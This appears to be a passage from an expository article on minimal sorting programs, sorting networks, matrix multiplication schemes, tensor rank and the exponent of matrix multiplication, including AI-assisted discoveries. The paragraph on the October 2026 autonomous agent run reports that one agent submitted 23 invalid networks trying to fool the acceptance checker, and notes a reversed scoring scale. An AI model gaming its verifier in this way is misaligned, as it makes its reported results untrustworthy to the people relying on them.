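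The 15-instruction program has no jumps. It makes all three comparisons and combines the yes-or-no answers into one number, using instructions that add or subtract the carry flag. It then uses that number to look up each item's final position in a table of 24 entries, and stores the item in that position. For the list 3, 1, 2, the table sends the first item to the third position, the second to the first, and the third to the second.

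These programs don't show that the brute-force search made a mistake, because they use kinds of code that it apparently excluded. Ullrich and Hack presume that DeepMind allowed only copies, comparisons and conditional copies, and their own search confirms the minimum for those instructions. The missing condition changes what "shortest" means:

| Program | What else it uses | Instructions in the text | Instructions carried out |
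|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | Nothing | 17 | 17 |
| Neri, without jumps | The carry flag and a table in memory | 15 | 15 |
| Neri, with a loop | Jumps | 14 | 10 to 20 |

A shorter program can take longer to run. Neri wrote a simple C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but AlphaDev's program took 6 to 29 percent longer to run, depending on the compiler and the processor.

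### Sorting networks

Counting comparisons instead of instructions gives a measure that doesn't depend on the processor. A sorting network is a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps, or comparators, that sorts every input of a given length. Dobbelaere lists the smallest known ones in *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*. The network for four items compares positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. Applied to the list 2, 4, 1, 3, it gives:

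| Positions compared | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Five comparators are the minimum for sorting four items, because log₂(4!) is more than 4. For five items, the same bound is 7 comparisons, which a method can achieve by choosing each comparison based on earlier results. A sorting network, whose comparisons are fixed in advance, needs 9.

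Checking a network is easier than checking most programs, because a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list. This is called the zero-one principle. To see why it holds, suppose a network fails on some list and puts a larger number, say 8, ahead of a smaller one, say 5. Replace every number in the input that is above 5 with 1 and every other number with 0. Each comparator still moves the items in the same way, except that it may swap two equal digits, which makes no difference. The output now has a 1 where the 8 was and a 0 where the 5 was, which is the wrong order, so the network also fails on a list of zeros and ones.

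The zero-one principle reduces the number of tests for 11 inputs from 39,916,800 orders to 2,048 lists. For n 32-bit integers, it reduces the number of inputs to test from 2^(32n) to 2^n (sorting.cr.yp.to, 2026). The same website provides software that uses the principle to prove sorting code correct. The principle doesn't cover programs like AlphaDev's, in which comparing and moving are separate instructions.

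### Proving that 11 inputs need 35 comparators

Harder (2020) proved in *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* that a sorting network for 11 inputs needs at least 35 comparators. A network with 35 had been known for decades, but the best earlier lower bound was 33.

Harder's search tracks which lists of zeros and ones are still possible after each comparator. For three inputs, it starts with eight lists, four of them sorted: 000, 001, 011 and 111. Comparing the first two positions turns 100 into 010 and 101 into 011, which leaves six lists. Comparing the last two positions leaves five, and comparing the first two again leaves only the four sorted lists. The fewest comparators needed for any set of lists is one more than the fewest needed after the best first comparator, so the search can compute the answer step by step.

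As in Ullrich and Hack's search, safe pruning accounts for most of the reduction in computation. If every list in one set also occurs in another, sorting the smaller set never takes more comparators than sorting the larger one, so a lower bound for the smaller set also applies to the larger. The same holds if the lists match only after renumbering the positions or swapping all the zeros and ones. Harder also generalized an older theorem that derives bounds for n inputs from bounds for n − 1.

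The search took 4 hours and 51 minutes on a 24-core processor and used up to 178 GiB of memory. A fast parallel program could easily contain a mistake, so Harder used almost three more days of computing to turn its output into an optimality certificate. The certificate has 12.7 million steps, each deriving a lower bound for one set of lists from bounds for other sets. A much simpler program, which Harder had proved correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, checked all the steps in 34 minutes. The result therefore doesn't depend on the search program being correct.

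The result for 12 inputs then followed without another search. Van Voorhis had proved that a network for n inputs needs at least log₂ n more comparators, rounded up, than the smallest network for n − 1 inputs. So 12 inputs need at least 35 + 4 = 39 comparators, and a network with 39 was already known.

Extending the search to more inputs soon becomes too expensive. Harder gives the number of sets for which the search had to compute a bound:

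| Inputs | Sets of lists |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34 |
| 7 | 550 |
| 9 | 206,279 |
| 11 | 2,462,890,689 |

The number grew 16-fold, then 375-fold, then about 12,000-fold. Better methods can still make a large difference. Harder's program solved the case of 9 inputs in half a second, which had previously taken 12 days on 144 computers, then 44 minutes with an improved version of the old method.

### The gap at 31 inputs

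For 13 inputs, the smallest known sorting network has 45 comparators, and the best lower bound is 44. The gap widens for larger inputs. For 31 inputs, Dobbelaere lists a lower bound of 141 and an upper bound of 180, so the best known network may be optimal or may have up to 39 comparators more than necessary.

Theorists know more about very large networks. In 1983 Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi found a construction whose size grows like n log n. This matches the comparison bound, so better networks can reduce only the constant factor. But at every practical size, their networks are far larger than the best known ones. People instead use Kenneth Batcher's constructions, which grow like n (log n)² but are much smaller at those sizes. These build large networks out of small ones, so an improvement to a small network carries over to the larger ones.

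Some records at these sizes have been easy to break with the right method. Comparators on different items can work at the same time, so a network's running time in hardware depends on its depth, which is its number of rounds. In *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels*, Wang (2025) reduced the best known depth for 27 and 28 inputs from 14 to 13. Wang's program combined the opening rounds of good networks for 16 and 12 inputs, added a sixth round one comparator at a time, and used a logic solver to find the rest of the network. The program took less than 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

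In October 2026, a system of AI agents that carries out research by itself tried and failed to find a sorting network for 31 inputs with fewer than 180 comparators. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan (2026), who describes the attempt in *Infinity Machine*, had told the system to look for an improvement in Dobbelaere's tables. One agent chose 31 inputs and wrote a program to check proposed networks on all 2³¹ lists of zeros and ones, which took about 15 seconds per network. Other agents then made six attempts to find a smaller network.

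Their closest attempt was a network with 179 comparators that sorts all but one of the roughly two billion lists. It isn't a sorting network, and repairing it may take more than one extra comparator. Two of the six attempts ran no new search at all, because the agents judged further searching hopeless. The run cost $7.59 and took 2 hours and 38 minutes, so its failure is very weak evidence that 180 is the minimum.

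The system's acceptance test was also faulty. The agent that wrote the task had reversed the scoring scale, so larger networks scored higher. A network with 186 comparators scored 1, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a correct network with 179 would have scored 0.364. The checking program correctly identified whether a network sorts, and it rejected all 23 invalid solutions that another agent used to try to fool it. But none of the automatic checks detected the reversed scale. The mistake didn't affect this run, because no agent found a correct network with 179 comparators. If one had, the system would have treated it as a worse result and left it out of the final report.

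## Multiplying small matrices with fewer multiplications

A better sorting network for a few items makes large networks smaller only by a constant factor. With matrices, removing one multiplication for one small size can slow the growth in the number of operations as matrices get larger. Volker Strassen discovered this in 1969, and people have looked for further reductions since, lately with machines.

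### Strassen's seven products

Let A be the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), and let B have rows (e, f) and (g, h). The school method of multiplying them takes eight multiplications and four additions. Strassen's scheme starts with seven products:

- p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₂ = (c + d)e
- p₃ = a(f − h)
- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + b)h
- p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

Adding and subtracting these gives the four entries of the answer:

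| Entry | School method | Strassen |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | ae + bg | p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ |
| Top right | af + bh | p₃ + p₅ |
| Bottom left | ce + dg | p₂ + p₄ |
| Bottom right | cf + dh | p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆ |

In the top right entry, for instance, p₃ + p₅ = af − ah + ah + bh, and the unwanted ah cancels.

This isn't worthwhile for ordinary numbers, because it saves one multiplication but takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. It helps when the eight letters stand for large matrices. One can cut an n × n matrix into four blocks, treat each block as a single entry, and multiply the blocks in the same way. Doubling n then multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, so the number of operations grows like n^2.807 instead of n³. The same idea works for other sizes. A 3 × 3 scheme with r multiplications gives growth like n^(log₃ r) (Rudich and Rousseau, 2026, *Lower Bound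 of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over Z*), so it beats Strassen's scheme only if r is 21 or less.

The scheme has to work on blocks, and XY and YX are usually different when X and Y are matrices. Strassen's products always keep the sum from A on the left, so they cause no trouble. A trick that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 does. For ordinary numbers,

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

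The product x₁x₂ depends only on a row of A, so it can be calculated once and reused for every column of B. Likewise, y₁y₂ can be reused for every row of A. For 4 × 4 matrices this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications, as the forum post *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out. But the identity assumes that y₂x₂ equals x₂y₂, which is generally false for blocks. Rudich and Rousseau mention a 3 × 3 method of this kind with only 21 multiplications, which for the same reason does not improve the growth rate.

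The minimum number of multiplications needed to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices is seven. According to *Partial Homogenization and the Structure of Optimal Algebraic Algorithms* (2026), Hopcroft and Kerr proved this in 1971, and so did Winograd, whose proof holds even if the entries commute.

### A scheme as a list of weights

Every scheme of Strassen's kind computes r products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of entries of A by a weighted sum of entries of B. It then adds up the products, again with weights, to get each entry of the answer C. The weights therefore describe the scheme completely. Write U(i, s) for the weight of entry i of A in product s, V(j, s) for the weight of entry j of B in that product, and W(k, s) for the weight of product s in entry k of C. Let T(i, j, k) be 1 if entry i of A times entry j of B belongs in entry k of C, and 0 if it doesn't. The scheme is correct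 exactly when

T(i, j, k) = U(i, 1)V(j, 1)W(k, 1) + ... + U(i, r)V(j, r)W(k, r)

for every i, j and k.

The three-dimensional array T is a tensor. Each term on the right is a simple tensor, built from three lists of numbers, so a scheme with r products is a way of writing T as a sum of r simple tensors. The smallest possible r is called the tensor rank of T.

For 2 × 2 matrices there are 64 equations. One of them covers the product ah in the top right entry. Since ah doesn't belong in that entry, the sum has to be 0. In Strassen's scheme, p₃ contributes 1 × (−1) × 1 and p₅ contributes 1 × 1 × 1, which add to 0. The product p₁ also contains ah, but it has weight 0 in the top right entry. If all 64 equations hold, the scheme is correct for every pair of 2 × 2 matrices, so checking it requires no test inputs or solver.

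Finding a scheme is far harder than checking one. For 4 × 4 matrices, a scheme with 48 products has 3 × 16 × 48 = 2,304 weights. Even if each weight can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10¹⁰⁹⁹ candidates. A computer that had tested a trillion per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁰. Checking one candidate means testing 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second.

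### Games, flips and evolved programs

In 2022 DeepMind turned the search into a game for a program called AlphaTensor. The game starts with the tensor T. Each move subtracts a simple tensor, and the game ends when only zeros remain, so the number of moves equals the number of multiplications. As in AlphaDev, which came later, a neural network guides a tree search. Because taking a tensor apart is hard, DeepMind produced many solved examples for training by adding random simple tensors together, which is easy.

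AlphaTensor's best-known result was a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 products, compared with 7 × 7 = 49 when Strassen's scheme is used twice. But the new scheme works only modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Any scheme with integer weights can be converted to one modulo 2 by replacing even weights with 0 and odd weights with 1. A scheme that works modulo 2 can fail for ordinary numbers, because a sum that should equal 1 may equal 3, which is the same modulo 2. Even modulo 2, a single move in AlphaTensor's search has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ options.

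The same year, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer introduced a simpler method, which starts from a correct scheme and changes it at random while keeping it correct. Suppose a scheme uses the product st in one entry of the answer and st′ in another, where s is a sum from A, and t and t′ are sums from B. It could compute s(t + t′) instead of st, and subtract st′ to recover st. This change, called a flip, leaves the number of products the same. But after many flips, two products with the same factor s may enter the answer in the same places with the same weights. Then s(t + t′) can replace both, which saves a multiplication.

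The flip graph has a point for every scheme and a line for every flip, and the search is a random walk on it. For 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2, walks starting from the school method's 64 products also reached 47, without a neural network. In early 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole restricted the walk to schemes with a certain symmetry and reduced the number of products for 5 × 5 matrices from 97 to 93.

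DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, searched for a program that finds multiplication schemes. It started from an ordinary numerical method, which gives the weights random values, measures how far the equations are from holding, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The method repeats this many times, then rounds the weights to whole or half numbers and checks the equations exactly. Rounding often ruins a nearly correct scheme, so success depends heavily on details such as how the program chooses its starting values, when it adds random noise, and how strongly it pulls the weights towards whole numbers.

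AlphaEvolve had language models rewrite those details. It ran each modified program on several matrix sizes, scored it by the fewest products it reached, and based further changes on the better programs. The language models produced code that was good at finding weights, so they didn't have to write down the 2,304 weights themselves, and AlphaEvolve didn't have to enumerate schemes. DeepMind tried the approach on 54 sizes, and it beat the best known number of products for 14 of them, including 4 × 4, for which it found a scheme with 48 products.

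Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, reports in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that AlphaEvolve needed language models to propose thousands of programs, while its predecessor FunSearch had needed millions. Davis calls this a "remarkable and unexpected improvement".

### What 48 products are worth

Davis was much less impressed by the 48-product scheme itself and doubted that it had practical value or much theoretical interest. Its weights were complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers. For matrices of real numbers, the count could therefore be anywhere from 50, if only one product was complex, to 144, if all of them were, and even 50 is more than Strassen's 49.

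That objection lasted two weeks. On June 16, 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, published a version with rational weights. They obtained it from AlphaEvolve's scheme by a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrices P, Q and R,

(PAQ⁻¹)(QBR⁻¹) = P(AB)R⁻¹.

One can therefore apply a scheme to PAQ⁻¹ and QBR⁻¹ instead of A and B, and then remove P and R⁻¹ from the result. Since P, Q and R are fixed, this changes only the weights, and the number of products stays at 48. With a suitable choice of P, Q and R, all the weights become real.

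Later versions reduced the number of other operations. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 additions, subtractions and scalings. It works in any number system that contains one half. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* lists another version that is less prone to rounding errors but takes about 25 percent more operations on large matrices.

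Davis's doubts about practical value still look right. Used recursively down to single numbers, the 204-operation version takes about 7.375 × n^2.792 operations. Winograd's variant of Strassen's scheme, which needs only 15 additions, takes about 6 × n^2.807. The 48-product scheme does less arithmetic only when the matrices have more than about a million rows, and so a trillion entries. It becomes worthwhile at smaller sizes if multiplication takes much longer than addition, but it saves only one multiplication in 49 at each level of recursion.

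Davis pointed out that the growth rate of n^2.792 was far from the record. Theorists already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37, though completely impractical ones, and the exponent has since fallen to 9/4. The scheme did, however, answer a question that had been open since Strassen's paper, whether 4 × 4 blocks could be multiplied with fewer than 49 products outside arithmetic modulo 2. It is less clear how much effort the answer took. Davis asked DeepMind to publish the human time, number of attempts and computing power behind its results, including the unsuccessful ones.

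No scheme with 47 multiplications is known outside arithmetic modulo 2. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding one, with complex weights allowed, as an unsolved problem for AI systems. Epoch AI thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum, but warns that someone might reach 47 through more computing power alone, without new mathematical insight.

### Closing the gap for 3 × 3 matrices

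The best known scheme for multiplying 3 × 3 matrices still uses 23 products, the number Julian Laderman achieved in 1976. Many other schemes with 23 products have been found, and *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) draws on a collection of more than 64,000. In 2003 Markus Bläser proved that at least 19 products are necessary, whatever weights one allows. The same general formula gives a minimum of at least 34 for 4 × 4 matrices, where the gap between the bound and the best known scheme is even larger.

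Modulo 2, whether 22 products suffice could in principle be settled by checking every possible set of weights, but there are about 10¹⁷⁹ of them. The lower bound on the number of products rose four times in 2026. It reached 20 in March, and two groups independently raised it to 21 in September. Rudich and Rousseau raised it to 22 soon afterwards, and in October Tomar proved that the minimum is exactly 23.

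These proofs exclude most candidates by considering special cases of the problem. Suppose, for example, that A has the same number t in all three diagonal positions and 0 elsewhere. Then each of the nine entries of AB is t times the corresponding entry of B, so computing AB takes nine products. Therefore, at least nine of the 22 products in a hypothetical scheme must not vanish for such an A. Modulo 2, this means at least nine of the sums from A contain an odd number of diagonal entries. Every other restriction on A gives a condition of the same kind, and there are 496 restrictions up to symmetry.

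Tomar's proof first shows that the 22 sums from A would all have to be different. There are 511 possible sums and about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 of them. The conditions and the symmetries of the problem reduce these to 75,327,600 sets. For each set, an exhaustive search found no sums from B and weights for the answer that would complete the scheme. The searches produced about 13 terabytes of certificates. That was too much to keep, so programs that Tomar had proved correct in Lean checked the certificates as they appeared and discarded nearly all of them. In a second version of the proof, Lean's small core evaluates every check.

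Rudich and Rousseau used agents running the AI model Claude to write the search code and nearly all of a million-line Lean proof. A person who wants to confirm what the proof establishes needs to read only the definitions and theorem statements, which take up about 1,000 lines, because Lean checks the rest.

Integer schemes also work modulo 2, so 23 is the minimum for integer weights as well. No 3 × 3 scheme with integer weights can therefore match Strassen's growth rate. The same argument covers fractions with odd denominators, which also have values modulo 2 (1/3 becomes 1, because 3 equals 1 modulo 2). A rational scheme with 22 products would therefore have to use a fraction with an even denominator, such as 1/2. No one has ruled out such a scheme. For rational, real and complex weights, the best proven bounds on the minimum are 19 and 23.

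The number of products is settled at 23 for integers, but the number of additions can still be reduced. *51 Additions per Recursive Step for Rank-23 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (Sidebottom, 2026) reduced it from 52 to 51 per recursive step, using a method that first converts the matrices to more convenient coordinates. An exhaustive search showed that 51 is the minimum for schemes equivalent to that one.

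For some rectangular sizes, the minimum number of multiplications is known. Yang (2026), in *New lower bounds on tensor rank of (n,2,m) matrix multiplication*, used the AI model GPT-6 to study the product of a 3 × 2 matrix and a 2 × m matrix. For m = 3, 4, 5 and 6, the new lower bounds are 15, 20, 25 and 30 multiplications, which schemes by Hopcroft and Kerr achieve. The bounds also hold for rational, real and complex weights. For a 4 × 2 matrix times a 2 × 4 matrix, the lower bound is 25 and the best known scheme uses 26.

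### An undecidability theorem about the right quantity

Most uncomputability theorems are about programs in general, but one is about tensor rank, the quantity these searches are meant to reduce. Shitov (2016) proved in *How hard is the tensor rank?* that no procedure that always halts can compute the rank of every tensor when the weights must be integers.

The equations for a scheme are polynomial equations with the weights as unknowns, so asking whether a tensor has rank at most r is the same as asking whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution. Shitov proved the converse, that from any system of polynomial equations one can quickly construct a tensor and a number r such that the tensor has rank at most r exactly when the system has a solution. The weights must be allowed to be the same kind of number as the solution.

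No general method can compute the rank of every tensor over the integers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that any program can be converted into a polynomial equation that has an integer solution exactly when the program halts. Shitov's construction turns that equation into a tensor whose integer rank depends on whether the equation has a solution. A procedure that computed the integer rank of every tensor would therefore solve the halting problem.

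The rank can depend on the number system even for very small tensors. The two numbers ac − bd and ad + bc take three multiplications if the weights are real. With complex weights two are enough, namely

P = (a + ib)(c + id) and Q = (a − ib)(c − id),

because ac − bd is (P + Q)/2 and ad + bc is (P − Q)/2i.

Whether a general method exists also depends on the number system. Modulo 2, there are finitely many weights to try, and the problem is NP-complete. It is also decidable for real weights, using memory that grows only polynomially, according to *Reconstruction Algorithms for Low-Rank Tensors and Depth-3 Multilinear Circuits* (2021). *The Complexity of Tensor Rank* (2016) reports that the problem is NP-hard for rational, real and complex weights.

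Rational weights were long the unsettled case. Shitov's theorem links them to the question of whether any procedure can tell which polynomial equations have rational solutions, a variant of the tenth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved in 2026 that no such procedure exists. Together with Shitov's theorem, this makes rational tensor rank undecidable.

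Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *Why should Z be Diophantine in Q?*, explain a closely related route to the same conclusion. This route expresses "x is an integer" using only equations with rational unknowns. Adding those equations for each unknown turns any question about integer solutions into one about rational solutions, so a method for the rational question would also answer the integer one. Their proof assumes three unproved conjectures to make the argument easier to follow. OpenAI's proof replaces these with theorems.

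The general results and the particular ones look like this side by side:

| Weights allowed | Can one procedure find the rank of every tensor? | Rank for 3 × 3 matrices | Upper bound for 4 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1, modulo 2 | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete | 23 | 47 |
| Integers | No | 23 | 49 |
| Rational numbers | No | 19 to 23 | 48 |
| Real numbers | Yes, but the problem is NP-hard | 19 to 23 | 48 |
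| Complex numbers | Yes, but the problem is NP-hard | 19 to 23 | 48 |

Undecidability does not predict where progress has been made. The rank for 3 × 3 matrix multiplication is known over the integers, where no general procedure for computing rank exists, but unknown over the real and complex numbers, where one does. This is possible because Shitov's theorem concerns all tensors, including those built to encode arbitrary programs, while 3 × 3 matrix multiplication is a single tensor. A program that just prints 23 gives its integer rank correctly. Proving that 23 is right took fifty years, and the proof avoided searching the infinite range of integer weights by working modulo 2.

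Undecidability also doesn't prevent a machine from finding better schemes. As with shortest programs, a long enough search finds any integer scheme that exists, but no general method can always show that none exists. Conceivably, no program can compute the integer rank of n × n matrix multiplication for every n, but Shitov's theorem doesn't imply this. Even if it were true, the rank for each particular n could still be provable.

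For complex weights, a procedure that always halts could in principle decide whether 47 products are enough to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. It would determine whether 4,096 equations in 2,256 unknowns have a common solution. The known general methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, so nobody can run them on a system of this size.

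## Proved and conjectured limits on running time

Nobody can determine in practice the fewest multiplications needed to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. For large matrices, mathematicians now know that the exponent ω, which describes how fast the number of operations grows with matrix size, is exactly 9/4. This kind of limit differs from uncomputability because it concerns one problem and applies to every algorithm for it, including those nobody has thought of yet.

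### Lower bounds, hypotheses and barriers

A proof of a lower bound specifies which operations an algorithm may use and shows that every such algorithm needs at least a certain number of steps. For example, writing down the product of two n × n matrices takes at least n² steps, so ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at least 2. Later discoveries cannot overturn such a bound, but an algorithm that uses other operations can avoid it, as counting sort avoids the lower bound on sorting by comparisons.

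Strong lower bounds are hard to prove, so theorists often work with hypotheses instead. If decades of effort have produced no algorithm faster than n³ for some problem, they may assume that none exists and work out what follows. A single new algorithm can refute such a hypothesis.

A barrier theorem, unlike a lower bound, shows only that one way of designing or analysing algorithms can't get past a certain point. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that the analysis then in use for matrix multiplication couldn't bring the upper bound on ω below 2.3725. In 2023 a refined analysis gave 2.371866, which didn't contradict the theorem because it covered only the older analysis. *Limits on matrix multiplication* (2018) discusses a later paper by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, which extended such barriers to "all known (and some unknown)" approaches. These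 broader barriers still didn't rule out methods with different ingredients.

### Small steps with an old method

Many researchers hoped that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, was 2, which would mean that multiplying two matrices takes hardly longer than writing down the answer. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," but admitted that it is hard to tell scientific thinking from wishful thinking on this question.

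For forty years, until autumn 2026, every improvement to the upper bound on ω came from the laser method. It starts with a small problem that takes few multiplications and contains several overlapping matrix products. Nesting many copies of this problem inside one another produces a huge number of larger matrix products, which still overlap. Setting some variables to zero removes the overlaps and leaves many separate products that can be computed together with a known number of multiplications, which gives an upper bound on ω. The difficulty is choosing which variables to set to zero so that as many products as possible remain.

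In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the bound to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They treated the choice as a numerical optimization problem in which any numbers that satisfy the constraints prove an upper bound. They used the gradient methods that train neural networks to optimize about 7 million numbers, compared with about 25,000 in earlier work, which lowered the bound by about 0.000097. They then had AlphaEvolve rewrite the optimization algorithm, which brought the total reduction to about 0.000162.

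| Date | Upper bound on ω | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.371866 | |
| 2024 | 2.371552 | 0.000314 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 0.000213 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.000162 |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | 0.113 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 0.008 |

Each step with the laser method was smaller than the one before, even though the last one used far more computing. Extrapolating from the first four rows would have suggested very little further progress. OpenAI's models then produced the next two bounds using different ingredients, and the September bound reduced the exponent about 700 times as much as the August one had.

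### Multiplying matrices with polynomials

The new ingredient is polynomial multiplication. Multiplying two polynomials with two coefficients each, such as a + bt and c + dt, takes three multiplications instead of the obvious four. For polynomials with m and n coefficients, one can evaluate both at m + n − 1 points, multiply the two values at each point, and work out the coefficients of the product from the results. This takes m + n − 1 multiplications instead of mn, if multiplying by fixed constants is not counted.

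OpenAI's proof uses this cheap operation to carry out matrix products. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, explains the main trick in a form that works even for a very small case. Let A = a + bt. Suppose the task is to multiply A by each of four numbers p, q, r and s, which takes eight multiplications, and also to calculate av + bu for two more numbers u and v, which takes another two. Now form three polynomials, where ε is a very small number:

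- E₁ = p − qt + εut
- E₂ = q − rt + εvt
- E₃ = r − st

Multiply each of them by A and add the results, shifting the second by one place and the third by two. Nearly everything cancels:

AE₁ + tAE₂ + t²AE₃ = pA − st³A + εt(u + vt)A.

The term pA affects only the coefficients of 1 and t, and st³A affects only those of t³ and t⁴. Neither affects the coefficient of t², which is exactly ε(av + bu), so dividing it by ε gives av + bu. The other coefficients give pA and sA, apart from errors proportional to ε, and AE₁ and AE₂ then give qA and rA. Each product AEⱼ takes three multiplications, so the total is nine instead of ten.

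Repeating the calculation with several values of ε and combining the results removes the errors. The repetition adds a lot of work in a small example, but it doesn't affect the exponent in a large construction. This method uses three small polynomial products to compute matrix products that would otherwise take ten multiplications. According to *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026), that already leads to an exponent below 2.74, lower than Strassen's 2.807.

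Larger versions do better. With c polynomial products, the same cancellation gives c + 2 results, at the price of slightly longer polynomials. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and applies it to all three dimensions of the matrices. The result is a scheme of Strassen's kind, whose exponent can come as close as one likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

| c | Exponent approached |
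|---|---|
| 3 | 2.691 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

With c = 10, the exponent is already below the August record. For large c, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c. Their ratio approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

OpenAI's own proof, released on October 6, showed that such methods exist but did not construct one. It relies on a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s, which involves assigning a positive number to every problem of this type, including matrix and polynomial products of each size. The numbers must add for separate problems and multiply for nested ones, and if one problem reduces to another, its number can't be larger. Many assignments obey these rules. Strassen proved that the largest number any of them gives to the product of two 2 × 2 matrices is 2^ω. OpenAI used the properties of polynomials to prove that no assignment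 gives this product more than 2^(9/4), or about 4.76.

Shpilka (2026) gave an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Pass's constructive proof followed a few days later, on October 30. Amanov and colleagues extended the bound from the complex numbers to every field, including arithmetic modulo 2.

For some rectangular matrices, the same ideas give the best possible growth rate for the number of operations. Multiplying an n × √n matrix by a √n × n matrix takes at least n² operations, because the product has n² entries. Amanov and colleagues show that about n^(2+ε) operations are enough for any ε > 0. The laser method could achieve this only when the shorter side was at most about n^0.32.

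### A barrier in the right place

Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the ingredients of OpenAI's proof can give a bound below 9/4. They used an assignment of numbers called F\*, which satisfies every rule used in the proof and gives the 2 × 2 matrix product exactly 2^(9/4). If those rules implied that the exponent was below 9/4, F\* would have to break one of them.

This barrier applied only to proofs using one set of ingredients, so it didn't prove a lower bound on ω. F\* might have broken some other rule that every genuine assignment obeys, and a proof using that rule could have gone further. Amanov and colleagues didn't know whether F\* broke such a rule. They noted that if F\* agreed with a genuine assignment on the problems they studied, ω would be exactly 9/4.

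Researchers could still use the barrier to guide their search, because any new ingredient that could lower the exponent had to violate one of the inequalities that F\* satisfies, and they could check whether a proposed ingredient did. A month later, OpenAI showed that this barrier was at the exponent's true value, whereas researchers had been able to get around the 2015 barrier.

### The proof that nothing beats 9/4

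On November 24, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, equals 9/4 over every field. Aaronson reacted mostly to the existence of a lower bound, since he had never expected proving any bound ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², were only multiples of n², which are consistent with ω = 2.

Maier (2026) outlines the proof, which is by contradiction, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. It uses an intermediate problem, checking whether all the words in a list are different. One way to do this is to sort the list, which puts equal words next to each other, and then compare neighbouring words. OpenAI considers networks of small tables that carry out such a check, with each table involving at most three bits.

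Suppose that some matrix multiplication algorithm has an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin. OpenAI shows how to use the algorithm to shrink one of these networks repeatedly. A separate theorem gives a minimum size for any network that performs the same task. Repeated shrinking would eventually go below that minimum, so no such algorithm can exist.

The number 9/4 comes from a geometric argument about how much each step can shrink. The proof assigns every problem a value that behaves like a distance between points. Matrix multiplication involves three shared indices (the row, the column and the one summed over), which form the corners of a triangle. The critical arrangement is a tripod with three equal legs, which gives this ratio.

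Lean has checked the theorem about the exponent. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reported on December 5 that the 257,771-line formal proof had been rebuilt successfully. The proof also passed a second checker, written independently in another programming language.

### What the exponent says about small matrices

OpenAI also gives a lower bound for each matrix size. Not counting additions, any method for multiplying two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions in total. For n = 4 this means at least 12, while the best known scheme uses 48 multiplications.

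For schemes of Strassen's kind, the exponent gives a slightly better bound. Used recursively, a scheme with r products has the exponent logₙ r, which can't be below 9/4, so r must be at least n^(9/4). The results are still weak for small matrices:

| Size | n^(9/4)/2, for any method | n^(9/4), for Strassen's kind | Older lower bound, any weights | Best known scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
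| 3 × 3 | 6 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| 4 × 4 | 12 | 23 | 34 | 48 |

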